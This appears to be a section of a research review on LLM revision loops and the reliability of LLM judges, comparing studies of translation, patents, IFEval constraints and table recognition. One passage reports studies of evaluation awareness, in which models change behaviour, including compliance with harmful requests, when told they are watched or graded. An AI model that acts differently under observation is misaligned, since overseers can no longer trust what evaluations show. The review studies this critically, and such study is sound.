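In a more recent experiment, the model revised its output without scores from a judge. Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations*, had Claude Sonnet 4 write advice for rice farmers from data on 28 fields in Fukushima, Japan. The model wrote the first version from a list of variables and a chart of how strongly each one affected predicted yield. In each of the next ten rounds, it chose further analyses, wrote the code for them, received the results and rewrote its advice. The whole conversation stayed in its prompt.

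Twelve crop scientists with doctorates then scored all eleven versions from 1 to 7 on seven criteria. They knew the texts came from successive revisions but read them in random order, without round numbers. The mean score rose from 3.68 at round 0 to 4.91 at round 3, then fell to 2.64 at round 10, about a point below the unrevised advice.

The early gains came largely from added detail. For temperature early in the season, the first version recommended shallow flooding during hot periods but gave no numbers. The round 3 version specified a water depth of 3–5 cm for cool periods and recommended windbreaks or covers if maximum temperatures stayed below 22 °C for more than five days. Later rounds kept adding analyses, reaching a total of 93 figures by round 10, and the advice became longer and more abstract. The scientists' score for conciseness fell from a peak of 4.83 to 2.33, and their scores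 for practicality and scientific credibility also dropped.

The expert raters' scores for attention to cost moved the other way, reaching 4.67 at rounds 7 and 8 and remaining at 4.50 at round 10, although the data contained no prices or costs. Even experts gave credit for economic reasoning that had no basis, because one of the criteria was whether the advice dealt with economics.

This decline shows that a text can get worse over repeated revision even without a judge's report. But the experiment is not a clean no-report control, because every round also added new analyses and lengthened the prompt. The added material, rather than the rewriting itself, may have caused the decline. The experiment also produced only one chain of revisions. Twelve scientists can establish fairly well how these eleven texts compare, but a second run of the same loop might peak at a different round or decline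 less.

### Revision with and without a report

*What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (Tan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a no-report control with human ratings. Four models translated literary texts in seven language pairs and then revised their own translations. In one condition, the prompt only asked for a better translation. In another, the model listed the errors in its translation before revising it. Professional translators marked errors in more than a million words of output without knowing which system produced each text. The table shows how scores changed from the first translation.

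| Generator and critic | Overall, plain revision | Overall, self-critique first | Accuracy, plain revision | Accuracy, self-critique first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +12.2 | +8.4 | +3.0 | +4.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | +4.4 | +3.3 | −2.3 | −1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +7.8 | +1.7 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | +5.6 | +5.5 | −1.2 | −0.6 |

People rated the revised translations better overall, so scores do not always stall as they did in 2024. But the self-critique did not cause the improvement. For every model, revision after a self-critique scored lower overall than plain revision, by margins ranging from 0.1 points for GPT-5.2 to 6.1 for DeepSeek-V3. On accuracy alone, the critique helped all four models slightly, by 0.2 to 1.4 points. Those differences are too small to rely on, though they are consistent with the idea that listing errors draws some attention back to the source text.

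The quality of the critiques may explain the result. DeepSeek-V3 listed 1,921 errors in its own translations, while an outside judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found 643 in the same texts. Only about 4% of DeepSeek-V3's errors matched one of the outside judge's in category, severity and position. Neither list is definitive, but a list that is three times as long and mostly contains different errors will prompt many unnecessary edits.

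The plain revisions mainly improved fluency and style. Tan and colleagues also measured the probability DeepSeek-V3 assigned to its own translations before and after revision. The revised versions were more probable as standalone text but less probable as translations of the source. They conclude that revision moves a text towards phrasing the revising model is more likely to produce. This is consistent with the 2024 paraphrasing test, so a judge from the same model may score the revision higher whether or not the translation has become more faithful.

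In *Vibe Patenting*, Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 draft patent applications for nine inventions and revise them over several rounds. A separately invoked review agent scored each draft from 1 to 10 and, in one condition, sent its report to the generator. At the model's lowest reasoning setting, the mean score rose from 5.43 to 6.71 with the report and to 6.33 without it. At a high setting, it rose from 6.26 to 7.18 with the report and to 6.73 without it. The report therefore added 0.38 and 0.45 points, and revision without it accounted for half or more of each gain. Because the same agent wrote the reports and gave the scores, these figures show that the drafts moved towards its criteria. Koike-Akino and colleagues warn against assuming that a professional would see equal gains.

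### How well outside judges track people

The rice study has the broadest test of outside judges. Fourteen models from five companies scored the same eleven texts as the crop scientists, on the same criteria. Their mean score rose from 4.78 at round 0 to a peak of 6.21 at round 4, then fell to 5.18 at round 10. The models gave higher scores than the scientists on every criterion, by 1.4 to 2.3 points on average.

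The panel of judge models ranked the rounds largely as the scientists did. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order, ranged from 0.58 for clarity to 0.90 for scientific credibility. For the overall average it was 0.76, but with only eleven texts the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.09 to 0.94. The panel's highest-scoring round was always within one round of the scientists'. Because scoring every round too high by the same amount does not change the ranking, Yamaguchi and colleagues propose using such judges to decide when to stop revising.

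The panel was much less useful for deciding whether ten rounds had done harm. It rated the last version above the first, while the scientists rated it more than a point below. The judges also differed widely from one another, which the panel's average doesn't show. Gemini 3.0 Pro's ratings peaked within one round of the scientists' ratings on seven of eight measures (the seven criteria and their average). Ratings from Claude Sonnet 4, which had written the advice, did so on one.

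That last result seems to conflict with the essay study, where an outside copy of the generator scored close to the annotators. But the two studies used different models and tasks. Pan and colleagues also measured how close the average scores were, while the rice study tested whether a judge could identify the best round, and a judge can do either without the other. Both studies support keeping the judge that measures progress out of the loop, but only Pan and colleagues compared it with an in-loop judge, and neither study shows that a copy of the generator is a safe choice for the outside judge.

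How well a judge can substitute for people also depends on the criterion. In the patent study, a professional attorney scored 22 drafts on the judge's five criteria. The judge's overall scores were 1.85 points higher than the attorney's, with a correlation of 0.72. The correlation was 0.83 for the quality of the figures but only 0.10 for the strength of the claims, the part of a patent that defines what it protects. The two differed by only 0.32 points on average on claim strength, so that correlation may be low because the drafts were too similar for either to rank. For how well the application would withstand an examiner's objections, the correlation was 0.04 and the judge scored 1.58 points higher than the attorney. If a revision loop raised the judge's score on this criterion, that would be little evidence that the attorney would see an improvement.

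### Small samples, loose rubrics and one model in both roles

Many of these results depend on very few people or texts. One student produced all the human scores in the self-bias study, and one attorney supplied the professional judgement in the patent study. More raters would reduce the influence of one person's taste, but they would not make up for having too few texts. The rice study already had twelve scientists, so more chains of revision would improve it more than another scientist would.

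Human ratings can also miss real changes. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026) had subject experts rate original responses alongside versions that a model had revised using critiques by human experts. The critique-based versions received the largest share of "no further improvement needed" ratings, but ratings of how much improvement was still needed did not differ significantly between the conditions (*p* = 0.55). When the question is broad and the raters vary, a null result like this could mean either that the critiques didn't help or that they helped modestly and the ratings were too noisy to show it. The flat human scores in the essay study are ambiguous in the same way. The scores for the GPT-4 translations are less so, because the reference made the remaining errors plain.

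The largest gap in this evidence is that the two experiments from 2024 and the literary translation study all had models criticise their own work. They therefore don't show how feedback from another developer's model would have affected the same drafts. Settling this would take an experiment in which a model revises the same texts with its own reports, with another model's reports and with no report, and people rate every round blind. Researchers have run parts of this comparison more cheaply on tasks where a program can check the answer.

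## Experiments on checkable tasks: what the judge's report does

A program can check the length of a response or the answer to a sum with very little computation. This makes it practical to revise the same drafts with a good report, a bad report and no report, and then score every result, as Kumar and colleagues did in October 2026. Unlike most of the human-rated studies, theirs used a judge from a different developer than the generators, so it shows how a model reacts to another model's feedback.

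### What a blind judge misses

The main task came from IFEval, a public set of instructions with constraints on things like length, format, capital letters and keywords. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B, wrote 1,080 responses, which together had to meet 1,664 constraints. Each model then revised its own responses, and IFEval's checking program scored the revisions. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash.

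The generator had the original instruction in its prompt throughout. Only the report differed between the five conditions:

- A blind judge saw the response alone, without the instruction.
- An informed judge saw the instruction too and described the defects in free text.
- An informed judge with a typed report could only name the constraints it thought the response had broken.
- The checking program supplied a perfect list of the constraints that had failed.
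- The no-report control sent only an instruction to revise.

Kumar and colleagues give an example, from another dataset, of what a blind judge misses. Someone wanted to know what it typically costs to build another storey onto a home, and a system answered that the passages it had retrieved did not include this information. A judge given only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When also given the passages, the judge reported that one of them included a price range per square foot.

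A more capable judge did not make up for the missing material. Kumar and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, whose prices differ by a factor of 10 to 17, on 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. They measured balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 0.5. The three judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it.

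Judges that cannot see the source material also raise many false alarms, and in a revision loop each false alarm is a request to change something that was already right. On news summaries, Gemini flagged 80% of the correct sentences when it could not see the article and 31% when it could. The rate rose back to 70% when Gemini saw the article alongside a correct human-written summary, apparently because it treated anything missing from that summary as an error.

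### One round of revision

The drafts met 84% of their constraints before any revision. The table shows the effect of one round of revision. The last column subtracts the change under the no-report control, and figures marked "about" are calculated from the published net changes.

| Report | Constraints fixed | Constraints broken | Change in pass rate | Report's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind judge | 90 | 331 | −0.145 | −0.170 |
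| Informed judge, free text | about 128 | 64 | +0.038 | +0.013 |
| Informed judge, typed report | about 93 | 78 | +0.009 | −0.016 |
| Perfect error list | about 111 | 13 | +0.059 | +0.034 |
| No report | 98 | 56 | +0.025 | |

For the blind judge the subtraction is

−0.145 − (+0.025) = −0.170

so its reports cost 17 percentage points compared with sending nothing. The bootstrap interval for the blind condition's own change runs from −0.168 to −0.123, well clear of zero. The reports made little difference to how many failed constraints the generator fixed (90 against 98), but it broke six times as many that had been met.

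Suppose an instruction asks for a reply entirely in lower case. A blind judge, which is given only the reply, could reasonably flag the missing capitals, and a generator that adds them breaks the constraint. Kumar and colleagues found that the blind judge had wrongly flagged 185 of the 331 constraints that broke. It had not mentioned the other 146, which broke as side effects of other edits. Satisfied constraints that the blind judge flagged were only 1.3 times as likely to break as those it didn't flag, compared with 2.8 times for the informed judge. Much of the damage under the blind judge therefore seems to come from extensive rewriting in general.

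The quality of the starting draft also matters, as it does in the self-correction formula of Yang, Zhang and colleagues. Under the blind judge, the generator fixed about 34% of the failed constraints and broke about 24% of the satisfied ones. If those rates held for worse drafts, revising with the same reports would leave a pass rate of about 59% unchanged and raise any lower one. In that case, a loop with a poor judge could raise pass rates in tests on weak drafts but lower them once the drafts got better.

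With the perfect list, the model fixed only about 13 more constraints than it did with no report, and it fixed well under half of those that had failed. Most of the list's advantage came from the model breaking 43 fewer constraints. Also, only 236 of the 1,080 responses were sent back when the list was used.

The informed judge's effect of +0.013 is small enough that Kumar and colleagues do not claim it beats sending no report on this task.

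### More rounds and partly informed judges

Kumar and colleagues ran three rounds on a subset of 300 responses, with new judgements each round. Under the blind judge, the pass rate fell from 0.851 to 0.731 in the first round, then to 0.706 and 0.683. Most of the loss came in the first round, although Kumar and colleagues describe it as compounding. Under the informed judge, the pass rate rose by 0.048, 0.025 and 0.002, ending at about 0.926. With the perfect list, it levelled off at 0.931.

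The no-report control gained 0.059 in its first round but ended the third at 0.899, about 0.01 below its peak. By then, revision with the informed judge had overtaken the control, but the lead was under 0.03, came from a single run, and disappeared when Kumar and colleagues sampled the judge once per draft instead of three times.

A judge that knows nothing about the task is an extreme case. In deployed systems, the judge more often sees the user's request but not the rules in a separate system prompt. To imitate this, Kumar and colleagues had another model remove the constraints from each instruction and showed the judge what remained. The pass rate fell by 0.080, with 66 constraints broken and 28 fixed. It fell by 0.080 and 0.084 in two repeat runs. The first result was 13.9 points below the no-report control, so a judge that knew the topic still caused most of the drop that a fully blind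 judge caused.

Showing the judge a random selection of the constraints, 63% of them on average, turned the loss into a gain of 0.042, close to the 0.048 from showing it all of them. Passing on only the blind judge's most severe complaint reduced the loss from 0.101 to 0.038.

### Scores and written feedback

On the same 300 responses, Kumar and colleagues kept the informed judge fixed and varied the form of its report. They also reran the perfect list for comparison.

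| Report | Change in pass rate | Difference from no report |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect error list | +0.074 | +0.015 |
| Free text | +0.059 | 0.000 |
| No report | +0.059 | |
| Score from 1 to 5 | +0.036 | −0.023 |
| Typed report | +0.013 | −0.046 |

Results were slightly worse with only a score than with no report, though the interval for the difference (−0.047 to −0.002) barely excludes zero. The judge gave the top score to 192 of the 298 responses it scored, so the scores did not distinguish among most of the responses.

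Revising with written feedback from the informed judge worked no better here than plain revision. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) reports a similar tie, with a mean change of −0.0122 on one dataset both with and without feedback. Revising with the typed report gave the worst results here, although the report came from the same judge and looked more precise. It wrongly listed 60% of the satisfied constraints as failed, compared with 52% for free text.

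Small differences in this table need caution, because the same condition can vary between runs. For example, the free-text report gained 0.059 here and 0.048 in the first round of the three-round run. Several repeats would make the result for scores more convincing.

A developer might instead send a score along with detailed feedback. *VQQA* (Song, Pfister and Song, 2026) tested this in a loop that improves videos by rewriting the prompt. The video generator, CogVideoX-5B, makes a clip. A vision-language model, which can take video as well as text, then writes questions about possible flaws and scores the clip from 0 to 100 on each. The questions with low scores go to a prompt refiner, which writes the next prompt. The system chooses which clip to return using a separate overall score for how well each clip matches the original request. In the standard design, the refiner does not see this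 overall score.

When Song and colleagues showed the refiner the overall score, average quality on an automatic benchmark of 1,400 prompts fell from 53.77% to 53.11%. They call the effect "optimization noise" and suggest that the score draws the refiner away from the specific flaws in the report. The evidence for this is weak. The averages combine two runs with different models in the judging and refining roles. With Gemini 3 Pro the result rose slightly, from 53.46% to 53.55%, and with Gemini 2.5 Pro it fell from 54.07% to 52.66%. About 70% of that fall came from one of the benchmark's seven categories, which tests for the right number of objects. The experiment gives no sign that the score helped, but the drop could easily be due to chance.

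### Is precision the explanation?

Kumar and colleagues explain their results by the precision of the judge's reports, meaning the share of complaints that point to a real defect. On instruction following, the generator fixed similar numbers of constraints across conditions (90 to 128) but broke anywhere from 13 to 331. On this explanation, false complaints do harm because the generator acts on them, so a judge that misses some defects but flags only real ones is safer than one that flags everything.

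Kumar and colleagues had not predicted this link with precision. Before the run, they had committed to a different ordering of the conditions, in which the typed report would beat free text, and that prediction failed. They noticed the link in the same data and then predicted it for two further tasks, where it held. But each of those tests ranked only three conditions, which would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six. One of the three was the perfect list, which is precise by design because it never flags a correct answer. They therefore call the account a description consistent with their loops, not a confirmed prediction.

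One of their own experiments counts against the simple claim that a more precise judge leads to more improvement. They changed the judge's question from whether a response was good to whether it satisfied every constraint in the instruction. The judge's false-alarm rate on satisfied constraints fell from 0.553 to 0.405, and it sent back 228 responses for revision instead of 275. The pass rate rose by 0.055 with the new question and 0.065 with the old one, a difference within noise, so this moderate improvement in precision produced no measurable gain. Precision may still matter over a wider range, since the blind judge and the perfect list are far apart.

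### Arithmetic, where revising did the damage

The two additional tasks were questions from HaluEval, a dataset about unsupported answers, and school-style word problems from GSM8K. Llama-3.1-8B wrote and revised 300 answers for each. On HaluEval, the blind judge saw the question but not the source text. On GSM8K, it saw the worked solution but not the problem. GSM8K answers were scored against an answer key, while on HaluEval a small model sometimes decided whether an answer matched the correct one.

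| Task | Correct before | Blind judge | Informed judge | No report | Perfect verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 77% | −0.037 | +0.013 | −0.030 | +0.047 |
| Arithmetic | 88% | −0.037 | −0.020 | −0.193 | +0.030 |

On arithmetic, the generator did by far the worst when it was told to revise without further information, changing 69 of its 265 correct solutions into wrong ones. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a second pass helps with instruction following because the generator can check its work against the instruction. A finished calculation contains no new evidence, so a request to revise it may only prompt a different answer.

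Applied to arithmetic, the subtraction gives an odd result:

−0.037 − (−0.193) = +0.156

By this measure, a judge that had never seen the problem improved the outcome by almost 16 points. This is probably because the control revised every solution, while the loop revised only those the judge had flagged. Even if the blind judge's reports were useless as advice, the empty ones may have protected correct answers by leaving them unrevised. A better control would send the same flagged drafts back for revision without the complaints. On instruction following, leaving drafts alone cannot explain the harm, because an unrevised draft loses no points.

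Kumar and colleagues then replaced Gemini with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge and ran each condition three times. They had not planned this experiment in advance.

| Task | Blind judge, three runs | Informed judge, three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | −0.092, −0.080, −0.120 | +0.071, +0.065, +0.050 |
| Question answering | −0.073, −0.063, −0.067 | +0.157, +0.150, +0.157 |
| Arithmetic | −0.037, −0.033, −0.020 | +0.057, +0.047, +0.060 |

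Blind reports lowered the results in all nine runs, and informed reports raised them in all nine. On instruction following, the informed judge's gains were about the same as the 0.059 from plain revision. On the other two tasks, its reports led to better results than the perfect verdict, which showed the generator that an answer was wrong but not why. Haiku is more capable than the 8-billion-parameter generator, so some of the gain may come from the judge working out the right answer and including it in the report. That helps the user, but the gain may not appear when the judge is no more capable than the generator.

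### How far the results extend to other generators

Both generators in this study are small by the standards of late 2026, and the same feedback can affect models very differently. Jiang and colleagues gave 19 models an exact list of their remaining errors for up to eight revisions, on tasks with constraints on length, wording and sentence structure. Averaged over the three types of task, Llama 3.1 8B met every constraint by the end in 75.8% of cases and Qwen3 14B in 43.2%. When both models started from the same drafts, all written by Qwen3 14B, Llama reached an exact word count and kept the required phrases in 84.6% of cases, compared with 15.8% for Qwen.

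GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%. Models like these can almost always act on a correct report on such tasks, so the main concern is the quality of the report. How they would respond to a wrong report is less clear. A stronger generator might notice that a complaint contradicts the instruction in its prompt and ignore the complaint, or it might carry out the bad advice more thoroughly. Repeating Kumar and colleagues' experiment with a frontier model as the generator would settle this.

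*Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (2026) gives weak evidence that more capable models benefit more from a judge's feedback. With Llama 3 8B, a judge's critiques lowered coverage of the known limitations of research papers by 12.62 points, while a stronger model improved on most measures after one round of feedback. Further rounds brought the stronger model smaller gains and sometimes made its output worse.

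Extra rounds also do little to help a generator that is stuck. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, 79% to 90% of the failed runs, depending on the task, repeated an earlier draft word for word. Deleting the earlier drafts and feedback from the prompt often broke the repetition but raised final success by only 10.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 5.0 for GLM-4 9B. No comparable experiment has shown what happens after the third round when a judge replaces the exact checker.

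A checking program also measures only part of what a reader cares about. Some of the blind judge's advice may have improved the prose while breaking the constraints, and the pass rate would reflect only the broken constraints. A judge that sees only the text is missing less information when the task is an essay or a report with few fixed requirements, so the 17-point loss should not be read as an estimate for ordinary writing.

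### Telling a generator that it will be scored

In all these loops, the generator receives feedback only after it has written something. Telling it beforehand that a judge will score its output could also change the first draft. A test of this would need to compare outputs from two prompts that differ only in a sentence announcing the judge, using an independent measure of quality. No published experiment appears to have done exactly this, although several come close.

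The closest study is *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (Covas and Hidalgo Toledo, 2026). They ran 100 debates about AI consciousness between copies of GPT-5.2 and varied only a notice about who was observing. Their main measure was how much word variety grew between the first and last rounds of a debate.

| Notice to the models | Mean growth in word variety |
|---|---|
| University researchers are evaluating | 24.9% |
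| Unnamed evaluators are watching | 24.2% |
| An automated AI auditor is evaluating | 22.2% |
| Nobody is observing | 20.6% |
| Researchers are the audience but are not evaluating | 17.7% |

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo's statistics don't support their conclusion that human evaluators have a stronger effect than an AI auditor. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between the first and last rows was significant. The AI auditor condition, which is the most like an LLM judge, differed from the condition with no observation by 1.6 points, and the variation between debates was much larger than that. Word variety also doesn't measure quality, and the models never received a score.

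Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, measured quality with a panel of LLM judges that did not know which prompt had produced each text. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. A direct appeal for effort produced the preferred text in 76.8% of decided comparisons and had a reliable effect in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Promising an outcome that the model had ranked highly, such as funding for a favoured cause, made no reliable difference in any combination. A few added words can therefore change a generator's first draft. But every prompt in the comparison mentioned the competition, so the experiment cannot show the effect of being judged. The appeal for effort also made the essays, abstracts and incident reports longer, and the panel tended to prefer longer texts.

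*Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* (Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) did vary the framing, giving GPT-OSS-20B arithmetic problems under exam-style and everyday prompts. The exam-style prompts lengthened its reasoning by about 300 to 360 characters, and accuracy rose by 2 points at one reasoning setting and 12 at the other. However, the exam-style prompts also asked for step-by-step work, while the everyday ones asked only for the answer. That difference alone could explain the longer reasoning.

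In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) told 35 open models directly that a grader would assess the response. This lowered average compliance with harmful requests from 18.0% to 13.2%. Telling the models that the situation was real lowered it further, to 12.2%, so the effect may have little to do with grading in particular. Refusing a harmful request is also different from writing a better answer.

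The missing experiment would be easy to run on IFEval. Researchers could add one sentence to half of the prompts and check the outputs with the program that Kumar and colleagues already used. This would show how much of a generator's reaction to evaluation begins before any report arrives.

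## Whether the judge's score can pick the best revision

If a loop uses the judge's score to choose among drafts, or to decide whether a revision should replace the previous draft, the judge must be able to rank versions of the same text. Developers usually test instead whether the judge's scores agree with people's across many different texts.

### Agreement across many texts

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) measured how far a judge's ability to score answers overall can differ from its ability to pick the best one. The data came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. Each of 5,000 prompts had four answers from Llama models with 70 or 405 billion parameters, and each answer had a reference quality score. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores.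 Teams often assume that a judge with this level of correlation is safe to optimise against.

Landesberg splits each score into two parts:

score of an answer = average score for its prompt + the answer's deviation from that average

The prompt averages account for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. If all four answers to a difficult prompt are poor and the judge scores them all low, the overall correlation rises, but this doesn't help choose among the four. Only the deviations from the prompt average matter for that choice, and the correlation between the judge's deviations and the reference deviations was 0.27.

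The cost of this weakness shows up in a measure called recovery:

recovery = (judge's pick − random pick) / (best answer − random pick)

Each term is a mean reference score, so 0% means the judge does no better than chance and 100% means it always finds the best answer. GPT-5 recovered 21.0%. If quality and scores followed bell curves and never tied, recovery would equal the correlation of the deviations, or 27%. Ties probably explain much of the shortfall, since GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of the pairs it could have ranked. If four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the judge gives them all the same top score, the choice is random and has an expected quality of 0.74. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) also found that judges' scores bunch near the top of the scale and often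 tie.

Easy comparisons can hide a judge's difficulty in telling similar answers apart. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers to the pool, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at separating similar answers. In a small pilot that was closer to the conditions of a loop, Llama-3.3-70B wrote all the answers, four fresh ones per prompt, GPT-4.1-mini judged them, and GPT-5.2 supplied the reference scores. The overall correlation was 0.70 and recovery was 2.2%, though the recovery figure is very uncertain because the pilot had only 24 prompts. Better judges can recover much more. On 500 of the main prompts, GPT-5.2 recovered 69.4%, compared with 18.6% for Llama-3.3-70B.

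Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, explain why a judge can rank a large collection well and still fail on close pairs. They use the Bradley–Terry model, in which each text has a strength θ and the probability that text *i* beats text *j* is

1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

The stronger text wins about 95% of the time when the gap in strength is 3, and about 52% of the time when it is 0.1. A judge that correctly orders texts with wide gaps between them will recover most of the overall order, however it orders the close ones.

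Brocai and Becker had six small models compare 200 school reading passages that teachers had ranked by difficulty. Each model compared every pair in both orders. GPT-5.4-mini chose the same passage both times for 96% of the pairs furthest apart in the teachers' ranking and 66% of the closest pairs. Gemma-3-4B did so for only 46% and 9%, yet its ranking of all 200 passages had a correlation of 0.68 with the teachers', about the same as GPT-5.4-nano's. Brocai and Becker conclude that inconsistency on close pairs is a poor predictor of how well a judge ranks a varied set of texts. This finding is less reassuring for a revision loop, because nearly all the pairs it compares are close.

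### Eight versions of the same table

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, Kim (2026) tested whether a judge's score could pick the best revision in a working loop. The generator received an image of a table and had to reproduce it as HTML. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was both the generator and the in-loop judge. The judge saw the image and the latest HTML, listed up to five errors and gave a score from 0 to 100. The generator then revised the HTML with the image and the list of errors in its prompt. After seven revisions, there were eight versions of each table, including the original output.

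The independent measure was TEDS, a similarity score based on tree edit distance. It treats a table as a tree of rows and cells and measures how much editing it would take to turn one tree into another. A perfect match scores 1. Kim calculated TEDS against a reference transcription only after the loop ended, so neither role had access to it. The test covered 476 tables from companies' annual reports and 272 from mixed documents, including scientific papers, newspapers and handwritten notes.

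On the financial tables, mean TEDS fell from 0.792 to 0.772, and 44% of that loss came in the first revision. By the end, 41.6% of the tables were worse than at the start and 23.9% were better. On the mixed documents, the mean rose by only 0.002, although 25.7% of the tables got worse and 20.6% improved. Severe losses, of more than 0.10, affected 11.8% of the financial tables and 4.4% of those in the mixed documents.

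Picking the version with the highest TEDS for each table would have raised the mean on both sets, as the last row below shows. But this requires the reference transcription, which a deployed loop would not have.

| Version returned | Change from first output, financial | Change from first output, mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Last | −0.0200 | +0.0020 |
| Random choice of the eight | −0.0143 | +0.0026 |
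| Highest judge score, earliest if tied | −0.0062 | +0.0072 |
| Highest judge score, latest if tied | −0.0179 | +0.0052 |
| Winner of a pairwise tournament | −0.0191 | +0.0060 |
| Highest TEDS | +0.0186 | +0.0260 |

On the financial tables, every rule that used a judge did worse than returning the first output. Choosing the highest score and breaking ties in favour of the earliest version beat a random choice on both sets. But quality on the financial tables tended to fall from round to round, so preferring early versions helps there even if the scores are meaningless. When Kim shuffled the scores while keeping the pattern of ties, choosing by the real scores was not significantly better than choosing by the shuffled ones.

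### Ties and unstable rankings

When two versions differed, the in-loop judge gave them the same score 49.1% of the time on the financial tables and 37.5% on the mixed documents. Even when the difference was large (at least 0.05 in TEDS), it gave them the same score 42.2% and 23.6% of the time, respectively. About four in five of its scores were 95 or higher, and it gave some badly damaged tables a score of 100 and reported no errors in them.

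A finer scale did not solve this. Kim had other models rescore some of the stored financial tables, without running the loop again. GPT-5.4 nano tied on only 6.4% of differing pairs, GPT-5.4 on 12.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 32.9%. For all three, the correlation between score and TEDS was slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero. A stricter prompt telling Gemini to assume that errors exist produced a weak positive correlation of 0.12, but Gemini's picks were still 0.0030 worse than the first output. Each of the other models rescored only 75 to 143 tables, so these tests could have missed a modest ability to rank.

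The rankings also changed when the judge rescored the same versions. Kim had the in-loop judge score all eight versions of 39 tables three more times, at the setting meant to make its output repeatable. All three scores matched for 68.6% of the versions, but the set of top-scoring versions stayed the same for only 16 of the 39 tables. Kendall's W, which is 1 when several rankings agree completely, averaged 0.36. That is close to the average of about 0.33 expected from three random rankings, although ties can also lower W.

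Repeating a judgement and taking the majority can remove some of this noise. In Yagubyan's *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared two strong answers 50 times on each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority, and it took 11 repeats for a majority vote to match the 50-vote result 95% of the time. Repeating every comparison that often would require many more judge calls in a loop, and the stable verdict may still be wrong. Each of Kim's three rescorings would have picked financial tables that were worse on average than the first output, so chance variation was probably not the only problem there.

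### Demanding a larger gain before accepting a revision

A cautious developer might replace an output only when a later version scores higher by at least a set margin. Kim simulated this rule on the stored versions, starting with the first output and comparing each later version's score with that of the version currently kept.

| Required margin | Change, financial | Tables replaced, of 476 | Change, mixed | Tables replaced, of 272 |
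|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | −0.0179 | 302 | +0.0052 | 124 |
| 20 points | −0.0020 | 12 | +0.0116 | 27 |
| 40 points | −0.0013 | 5 | +0.0093 | 15 |
| 60 points | 0.0000 | 0 | +0.0001 | 2 |

With a margin of 0, a revision replaces the current version even if it only ties its score, so that row matches the results for taking the latest of the top-scoring versions. On the financial tables, larger margins reduced the loss only by rejecting nearly every revision, and a margin of 60 rejected all of them.

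The evidence for the judge is strongest on the mixed documents. Requiring a margin of 20 points changed about one table in ten and captured 44.5% of the possible gain, with a 95% interval of +0.0032 to +0.0214 for the change in mean TEDS. This suggests that a very large jump in score can be informative even when small differences aren't. However, Kim chose the margin after seeing the results. The simulation also can't show what would happen in a live loop, where accepting or rejecting a draft changes what the generator revises next.

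### Why the tables got worse

Some of the losses occurred because the judge and the reference transcriptions followed different conventions. In the financial reference transcriptions, a section label, such as a heading for a group of rows, sits in an ordinary cell in the first column. The judge called this layout an error that obscured the hierarchy, so the generator turned the label into a merged cell across the full width of the table, which lowered TEDS.

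With help from a language model, Kim audited 48 of the judge's complaints about 40 tables. In the first set of labels, 28 complaints were contrary to the reference and 12 were real errors. Kim then labelled the same complaints without seeing the first labels, and counted 34 as contrary to the reference and 8 as real errors. Most of the 34 concerned conventions, and only four described something that was not in the image.

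This affects how much weight to give the decline. A merged heading may suit a human reader well, and Kim collected no human ratings. Kim argues that the damage was structural, since scores also fell on a version of TEDS that ignores cell contents. But that version uses the same reference, so a change of convention would lower those scores too. The loss is real for a program that expects the reference format. A judge cannot enforce format rules it hasn't been given, much as Kumar and colleagues' blind judge could not enforce an instruction it had never seen.

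The average loss also occurred without the judge's complaints, however. On 99 of the same financial tables, mean TEDS fell by 0.0122 both with the judge's report and in a no-report control (*p* = 0.76 for the difference). In this loop, the report reduced the share of revisions that changed nothing from 84% to 54%, but the good and bad changes cancelled out. With the report, 35 tables did better than without it and 30 did worse, and the average absolute difference between a table's two results was 0.041.

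A second control tested whether open-ended rewriting was the problem. Kim ran two conditions from the same stored first outputs and provided no judge's report in either. In one, the prompts asked only for improvement. In the other, they also told the generator to keep the previous HTML unless the image clearly showed a mistake, and not to change rows, columns or merged cells needlessly.

| Instruction | Severe losses, financial | Severe losses, mixed |
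|---|---|---|
| Improve the table | 17 of 476 (3.6%) | 6 of 272 (2.2%) |
| Improve it but preserve the structure | 4 of 476 (0.8%) | 2 of 272 (0.7%) |

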